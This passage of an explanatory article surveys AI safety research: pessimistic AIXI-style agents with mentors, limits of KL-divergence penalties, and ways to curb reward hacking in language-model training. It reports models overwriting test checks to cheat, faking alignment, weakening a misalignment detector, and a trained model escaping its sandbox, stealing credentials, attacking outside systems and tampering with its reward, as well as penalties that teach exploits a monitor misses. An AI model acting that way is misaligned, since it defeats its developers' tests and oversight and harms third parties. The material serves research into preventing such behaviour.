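The better the agent is doing, the less risk it will take. Designers could get the same result by leaving the prior's range at 0 to 1 and scaling the real rewards to fit in the top 1 per cent of that range.

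The same calculation deters the agent from both the pit and the tamper switch. At door B, with L at 100, the agent stays away if it gives disaster a probability of just over 0.4 per cent, however attractive the door otherwise looks. The switch is the harder case because the agent may correctly predict that the display will show 1 forever. But it has never seen what happens after someone fixes the display, so a world in which the reward then drops to −100 fits its experience just as well as the real one. Pressing the switch could raise the agent's value by at most 0.4 but could lower it by 100.6. Unlike the agent in Kosoy's design, this agent therefore doesn't need to know which states are corrupt, provided it gives the bad world enough weight.

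### When a mentor takes over

The Golden Handcuffs agent follows its own reward-maximising policy unless one of two triggers hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program.

- **The safety trigger:** if the highest value the agent can expect is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. With L at 100, a 2 per cent chance of unavoidable, endless −100 is enough.
- **The random trigger:** at step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

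The random trigger lets the agent learn about routes it would never risk by itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, it works out like this:

| Step | Chance that a mentor takes over | Length of the mentor's turn | Approximate share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 steps | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 3% |

The safety trigger becomes rare too. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which it applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

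L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is again the real world's initial weight. With L at 100, γ at 0.9 and w at 1/1,000, that is about 6,900 steps.

### Measuring novelty

Everything an agent does is new in some trivial sense, so the theory has to distinguish important novelty from the ordinary kind. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at a particular moment. A short program can halt the first time someone overwrites the reward display. A program that halts at an unremarkable moment in the agent's 48,317th hour of cleaning would have to contain something like the number itself.

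For each program that halts at a given moment, the agent's prior includes a world in which the reward permanently falls to −L at that moment. Worlds with shorter programs get more weight, so the agent takes the threat most seriously at moments that a short program can single out. If the threat is large enough, the safety trigger hands control to a mentor. When the agent acts for itself, it never chooses an action that would bring about such a moment.

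The safety theorem follows from this. Let K be the length of the shortest program that recognises a certain event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Making the description one bit longer doubles the L that the designers need. Unlike the condition on β in the 2020 design, this one does not depend on how complicated the real world is.

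The caution doesn't stop the agent from acting altogether, because few moments can be this novel. If each halting program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), the total weights for all the moments in a history add up to less than 1. So fewer than 100 moments can have a total weight of 0.01 or more.

An event also becomes less novel each time it happens. If L is 100 times the minimum for some event, the theorem implies that the agent won't cause any of the first nine occurrences, but it doesn't rule out the tenth. Mentors can therefore make an action available to the agent by repeating it, whether the action is useful or a harmful mistake.

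### How well the agent performs

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, the gap is the value that mentor would get by taking over from there, minus the agent's own value, or zero if the agent is ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the squared gaps over T steps add up to at most a multiple of T^(2/3) ln T. So for any fixed ε above zero, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), which they describe as regret of order T^(2/3 + ε). Ignoring constants and the small ε in the exponent, the agent would fall short on 10 per cent of steps in a lifetime of 1,000 steps and on 1 per cent in a lifetime of a million.

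This improves on the 2020 result, which gives no rate. But as with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already in a trap could still satisfy the guarantee, and only the safety theorem keeps the agent out of traps.

The constants in the bound are also enormous. One term is 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3). A squared gap can't exceed 1, so the theorem is uninformative as long as this term is larger than T. With L at 100, that lasts for about 230 trillion steps. Doubling L to cover events one bit more complex makes it last about 64 times as long. If K + C is 50 bits, L has to be about 10¹⁵, and the theorem is uninformative for more than 10⁹² steps. These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might do far better. Ebtekar and Cohen want experiments to find out whether designers can get enough safety and performance at the same time.

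### Staying close to a human policy

Instead of fearing unfamiliar outcomes, an agent could avoid behaving in ways a human wouldn't. Developers of chatbots already use a version of this idea, penalising a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the agent's policy π from a base policy b:

Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / b(a)).

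If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy would never take the action, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules out every such action.

The difficulty is that the base policy normally imitates people, and a careful imitator can't be certain how people would behave in a new situation (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*). If no human would press a certain button but the imitator assigns a 1 per cent chance to pressing it, an agent can press it every time for a KL penalty of 4.6 nats.

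They prove that this weakness is general when the imitator weights every computable model of human behaviour by simplicity. The proof again uses twins, pairing each model of the human with another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest reward. Both models fit the training data equally well, and if the event is simple, the second program is only slightly longer. After the event, the agent can copy the second model for the rest of its life for a small, one-off penalty. The untestable possibilities that make a pessimistic agent cautious therefore let this agent do almost anything.

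More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher and got a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

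The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. Most of the divergence from the original model came in the first few replies, because after several silences the original model also predicted another. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent. A limit of 10 nats allows the agent to adopt a behaviour that the original model would show in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often.

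The experiment shows that a tight limit on divergence can still let a model settle into behaviour its human examples would not support. That behaviour, condescending silence, was not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test whether near-optimal policies are simple, which the theory also requires. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common even though the average divergence per word was lower, so developers should monitor the total divergence.

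The danger comes from maximising reward within the limit, so imitation alone may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction.

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. In this invented driving example, it has two models left:

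| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the human | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Second model of the human | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If one of the models is right, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within that divergence of the human. An earlier theorem about this imitator implies that the number of its requests for help over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a handful of separately trained models where a catastrophe is possible, because all of them might miss the same possibility.

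### Where the protection runs out

Golden Handcuffs rules out an event only if L is large enough for the event's complexity, and the harms that matter may be hard to describe. For example, a program that detects when the supervisor has lost the ability to judge the agent's work might be extremely long. The agent would still stop short of a harmful step if that step were also the first instance of something simple, such as a first message to a government office. Gradual harms are more worrying, because they may not include any such step. If a chatbot flatters its user a little more each week, there may never be a moment that a short program could pick out.

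Another problem is that the size of C depends on the programming language used to define the agent's prior, and a poor choice of language could make the necessary L absurdly high.

The theorem's protection also depends on the mentors never causing a catastrophe. A mentor who takes over in the middle of the agent's plan has to start from the situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no direct reason to resist a takeover, but it also has no reason to make sure that its successors would allow one.

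The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. If the mentors can't achieve a superhuman result that a short program could recognise, the agent can't be the first to achieve it. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

Finally, no computer can run the agent. Restricting it to events that a program can recognise quickly, as in the 2020 design, would make it computable but still very slow.

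### From AIXI to language models

AIXI Labs plans to adapt conservative variants of AIXI to agents built on language models. The organisation has strong links to this research because its core team consists of Ebtekar, Hutter and its founder, Cole Wyeth, according to its 2026 job advertisement. The advertisement is for a researcher to help build its experimental work "essentially from scratch", by testing predicted risks such as deception and then safeguards against them.

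These designs don't transfer directly to language models, which have no explicit prior in which to include a reward of −L. Squeezing the rewards into a narrow range wouldn't help either, because a policy gradient method that subtracts a baseline and rescales its training signals would learn the same thing from rewards between 0.99 and 1 as from rewards between 0 and 1. The pessimism therefore needs another source, and Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, suggests detecting inputs unlike the training data, perhaps with a model made up of several experts. Such a detector would need to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably, which is also the unsolved part of the mentor design by Plaut and colleagues.

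A reader of Wyeth's essay objects that AIXI theory assumes the agent already has the goal its designers gave it. If training produces a model with a goal other than reward, the threat of −L may not influence it. Wyeth replies that companies increasingly train models to earn reward across a wide range of tasks, and that a system able to generalise well enough to be dangerous might also generalise towards reward. The o3 checkpoints that sided more and more with their grader fit this view, although Olmo showed no such change. Wyeth is unsure, and expects AIXI theorems to hold for real systems only in the limit, at best. Wyeth therefore puts more hope in guarantees that could survive large errors, and in a system that avoids doing too much damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals.

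Besides the complaint that AIXI ignores what people mean by a reward, one reader of the launch announcement asked what would happen if research on AIXI led to more capable systems that pursue only reward. AIXI Labs answered that it does not intend to train language models to be more like AIXI and would probably argue against doing so. It agreed that the worry has some basis, but thought that only useless safety research could avoid it entirely. Another reader proposed a small test system in which a language model suggests actions and writes reward programs for an AIXI-style planner. AIXI Labs already had roughly the same idea, which it called MC-AIXI-LLM.

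AIXI Labs thinks its safeguards could plausibly succeed only if advanced AI takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy, and it isn't confident of either. It also expects to need new science about how neural networks learn. The lab thinks even a failed safeguard could be useful, because attacking it might expose subtler dangers than researchers could otherwise demonstrate.

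## Can language-model training be steered away from exploits by changing what the model tries?

Pessimistic agents stay out of traps by leaving unfamiliar actions to a mentor. Developers can't build that kind of caution directly into a language model, but they can influence what it tries during training by choosing the model they start from, the instructions it sees and the tasks it practises on.

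### Learning only from its own attempts

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so the only randomness is in sampling that token from the model's probabilities. The reward usually comes only at the end of the text.

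Training samples attempts from those probabilities and makes the ones that score well more likely. If the model never tries an exploit, training doesn't directly reinforce it. The same was true of Turner's robot, which never tried pressing its own button.

Suppose a model uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO compares attempts in groups of 16. The chance that a group contains the exploit is

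1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016,

or about one group in 63. That sounds rare, but training uses many groups. If each step uses 64 of them, or 1,024 attempts, the exploit turns up about once per step. The table shows how often training would meet an exploit if the model's rate of trying it never changed.

| Rate of trying the exploit | Groups that contain it | Expected occurrences in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
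| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 102 |
| 1 in 20 | 56% | 5,120 |

How strongly GRPO reinforces an exploit depends on the other attempts in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, if the exploit gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 attempts fail and get 0, the exploit's score is about 3.9, which strongly reinforces it. If seven of the others succeed honestly, its score is 1. If all 15 do, its score is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. Exploits therefore spread most easily on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

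A prompt can greatly change these odds. Suppose the exploit takes three unusual choices in a row, each with a 10 per cent probability, which gives the rate of 1 in 1,000. If a different prompt raises each probability to 30 per cent, the rate becomes 27 in 1,000, and the share of groups that contain the exploit rises from 1.6 per cent to about 35 per cent.

The starting model matters too. Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents about Claude's tendency to cheat could raise or lower the trained model's rate of cheating, even though the documents contained no demonstrations. But a model may learn to cheat without such training. In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B could earn its reward either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that tested its answers. Nobody taught it this trick or mentioned it in the prompt, yet it learned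 to cheat in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 steps.

### From cheating to sabotage

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also become misaligned more broadly. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested this on programming tasks from the company's real training, chosen because they allowed cheating. The researchers first described ways to cheat to a pretrained model, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then taught it to use them.

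The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted sabotage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being detected.

RLHF only partly fixed the problem. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but not in programming work, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the remaining misbehavior. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment is better evidence of what cheating leads to than of how often models discover it.

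In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable. They call the result Hacker-Opus and think a real training run could plausibly produce a similar model if a company made little effort to prevent cheating.

Hacker-Opus went much further than gaming tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, it attacked an outside system that it had described as real, although the instructions put everything outside the test off limits. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons, then carried out its own. The model was also willing to tamper with its own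 reward function. The checkpoint this training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have brought a high reward. Ordinary alignment tests often have no clear grader, so a model like this is hard to catch. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or reward-seeking beyond the current task. The 2025 model did attempt sabotage, so cheating doesn't always lead to the same kinds of misconduct.

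These exercises resembled three incidents, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their comparison of the model before and after training supports this, but can't by itself separate the effect of the cheating from that of the rest of the training.

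### Giving the model permission

Anthropic found that strict instructions not to cheat made models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to the headline of The Decoder's report. With inoculation prompting, developers instead tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, then remove that instruction before release.

A model that is rewarded for cheating after being told not to becomes more likely to cheat against its developers' wishes, and that tendency could carry over to lying and sabotage. If its instructions allow cheating, the same reward is less likely to make the model disobedient in general. A warning may make cheating rarer at first, but rewarding any cheating that still occurs then reinforces disobedience.

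In the 2025 experiment, giving the model permission to cheat removed most of the wider misconduct, but the model still learned to cheat. The method therefore changes what the model generalises from the exploit and may do nothing to stop the exploit.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers instead of exploring for itself. Anthropic's summary gives the example of adding an instruction to hard-code the solution so that it passes the tests. Across four settings, the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and nearly as much of the intended skill. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that a single system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, could reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

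Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt works better if it makes the model misbehave more before training. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model can either cheat or work honestly, and p is its probability of cheating. Training it to imitate one example of cheating raises the log-odds of cheating in proportion to 1 − p. With an ordinary prompt and p at 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99. If the prompt requests cheating and raises p to 0.9, 1 − p is only 0.1. Because the model is already likely to cheat under that prompt, the example changes it less, and less of the change can carry over to other prompts.

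The best wording seems to depend on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, specific instructions worked best, such as a request for code that works only on the given test case, but writing them requires the developer to know how the model will cheat. General permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, possibly because the model produces its own attempts there, so any cheating is already a response to that permission. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from elsewhere and may not match a vague instruction. Training on examples that contradict the instruction, such as honest answers to prompts requesting dishonest ones, might also teach the model to ignore its instructions.

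Inoculation can also make some misconduct depend on the prompt instead of removing it, and standard tests can miss what remains. Fine-tuning on code with security flaws can make a model misbehave well beyond programming. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on such code with a system prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. An earlier study had found that this prompt reduced the wider misconduct under standard evaluation, but the inoculated copies still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including a harmless one.

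That experiment used supervised training and told the model that it was evil, which is different from telling a well-behaved assistant that it is allowed to game a test. Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning may therefore not have the same lasting effects. The result still means that developers should test an inoculated model under many different prompts before trusting it.

### Choosing among motives

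A broader proposal is to shape which motives a model explores, as well as which actions. A "motive" here is a general pattern inside the model that influences its behaviour across many tasks, such as a tendency to help the user or to look for whatever the grader will accept. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

When the goal of helping and the goal of satisfying the grader lead a model to produce the same output, both earn the same reward. Training then strengthens whichever goal happens to be active when the model succeeds.

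Supporters argue that if a helpful motive can earn as much reward as a harmful one, steering the model towards the helpful one creates little pressure to evade the steering. By contrast, if a developer blocks an action that earns high reward, training will favour any way round the block, including deception. Supporters expect work on steering motives to be neglected, because researchers who want more capable models have a strong incentive to widen the search for successful actions but less reason to care why the model takes them.

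Some evidence fits the argument. Fine-tuning on insecure code causes much less general misconduct if the prompts present the code as teaching material. Training on correct answers can make a model cheat more if the reasoning that led to those answers dwelt on exploits. However, these experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of exploring different motives from that of exploring different actions.

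One critic points out that if many motives earn the same reward, a deceptive motive can survive training as easily as a helpful one. Supporters reply that they mean only to reduce the pressure towards deception. Their reply is weakest where a task rewards cheating, because an honest model then scores lower than one that cheats.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may not preserve the character a model starts with. Networks that start with random weights can reach superhuman skill through reinforcement learning alone, without a human-like character to build on. So with enough training, a language model might drift away from the character its developers chose.

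Skills and motives are also hard to separate. One suggestion is to label competitive training tasks so that a model confines any ruthlessness it learns to those tasks. The skills would still have to carry over to ordinary use without the ruthlessness, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably. Rewarding the model for reasoning that looks well-intentioned could teach it to write such reasoning without changing its motives. A sufficiently capable model might also influence its own exploration and thereby the results of its training.

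Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes choosing in advance the motive behind any cheating that training fails to prevent. The name refers to the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model a comparatively harmless motive for cheating, in the hope that rewarded exploits strengthen that motive and not a desire for power. After deployment, developers could try to satisfy the motive so that it no longer leads to cheating. The design, so far only a proposal, is compatible with inoculation prompting.

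### Letting the model cheat in a removable part

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to confine the effects of cheating to a part of the model that they could delete. Their method, GRAFT, starts by adding two sets of new neurons to a pretrained model, one to keep and one to discard, and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

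Both sets are active while the model attempts its tasks. If a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the discard set learns from it. Otherwise, both sets do. The researchers also train the keep set by itself on other tasks, which in the main experiment offer no way to cheat. When training ends, they delete the discard set.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it, unlike the penalised agent in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting world.

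The main test used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns its solution and the code that checks it. It can cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it may use each number only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor catches only replaced checks. After preparatory training, the model already cheated on 4.7 per cent of its attempts, so it was sure to come across these exploits early in reinforcement learning.

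| Training method | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|
| No intervention | On most attempts, by replacing the check |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, by deleting the rule |
| Both sets learn from everything, then one is deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Close to 0% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could see, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. GRAFT removed nearly all the cheating and raised the share of puzzles solved honestly by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. Inoculation prompting reduced the cheating without eliminating it, although it matched GRAFT in a version of the experiment where only half the prompts allowed cheating.

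GRAFT may work partly by changing what the model tries. During training with both sets switched on, the model replaced the check on up to 38 per cent of attempts, but the exploits that the monitor couldn't detect never spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning reward from one exploit has less to gain from others, so it tries them less, an effect they call "preempting exploration". This can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller tests the model kept using undetectable exploits throughout training.

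It also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. Ward and colleagues tried a version of GRAFT for supervised fine-tuning with the larger Qwen3-32B, labelling only a fifth of the examples of cheating. When they instructed the finished model to cheat on 99 programming tasks, it never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30 per cent of them. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The results come from a single training run for each method.

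The method can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because then it has no honest attempts to learn from. It can also fail if the discard set learns only the exploits that the monitor catches and the keep set learns the rest. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), on Anthropic's research blog, also stresses that the reinforcement learning experiments used small models and simple monitors.

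### Repairing the task instead

The most direct remedy is to remove the exploit from the environment. The model may still try it, but the attempt earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. *Steering RL Training* uses this remedy as its benchmark, testing whether a model trained with an intervention in an environment with a loophole cheats as little and performs as well as a model trained without the loophole. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, preventing the cheating also prevented the misconduct that followed from it.

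When developers know about a flaw and can fix it, doing so is better than inoculation or GRAFT because it doesn't depend on how the model generalises. But finding every flaw is difficult. Qi and colleagues say that cheating is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably get harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend attacking environments to find their weaknesses and monitoring what models do in training, with inoculation prompting to limit the harm from whatever these measures miss.

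Anthropic has taken a similar approach. In September 2026, it reported that its models behaved better on tests related to the security incidents, with some evidence that updated training environments were responsible. It also said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was.

A model that stops cheating in repaired environments may still cheat elsewhere. A commenter on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that the model's record would be consistent with never cheating or with cheating only in some circumstances.

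Training could teach a model to cheat selectively. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1, honest work succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks, and developers have fixed the exploit in 90 per cent of tasks. Cheating on every task then earns an average of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for honest work, so training discourages it. But a model that recognises the unfixed tasks and cheats only on those earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is more than it would earn by always working honestly.

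Another commenter compares the solution to policing. Developers could keep investigating and set traps in environments that models have exploited before. If half of the tasks that look exploitable were traps with a reward of −1 for cheating, cheating on them would earn 0 on average, and honest work would again be the better choice. This works only while the model can't tell the traps from real flaws. If it learns the difference, it also learns from the traps where cheating is safe, much as Qwen3-8B learned from the penalty in the Countdown test which exploit the monitor couldn't detect.
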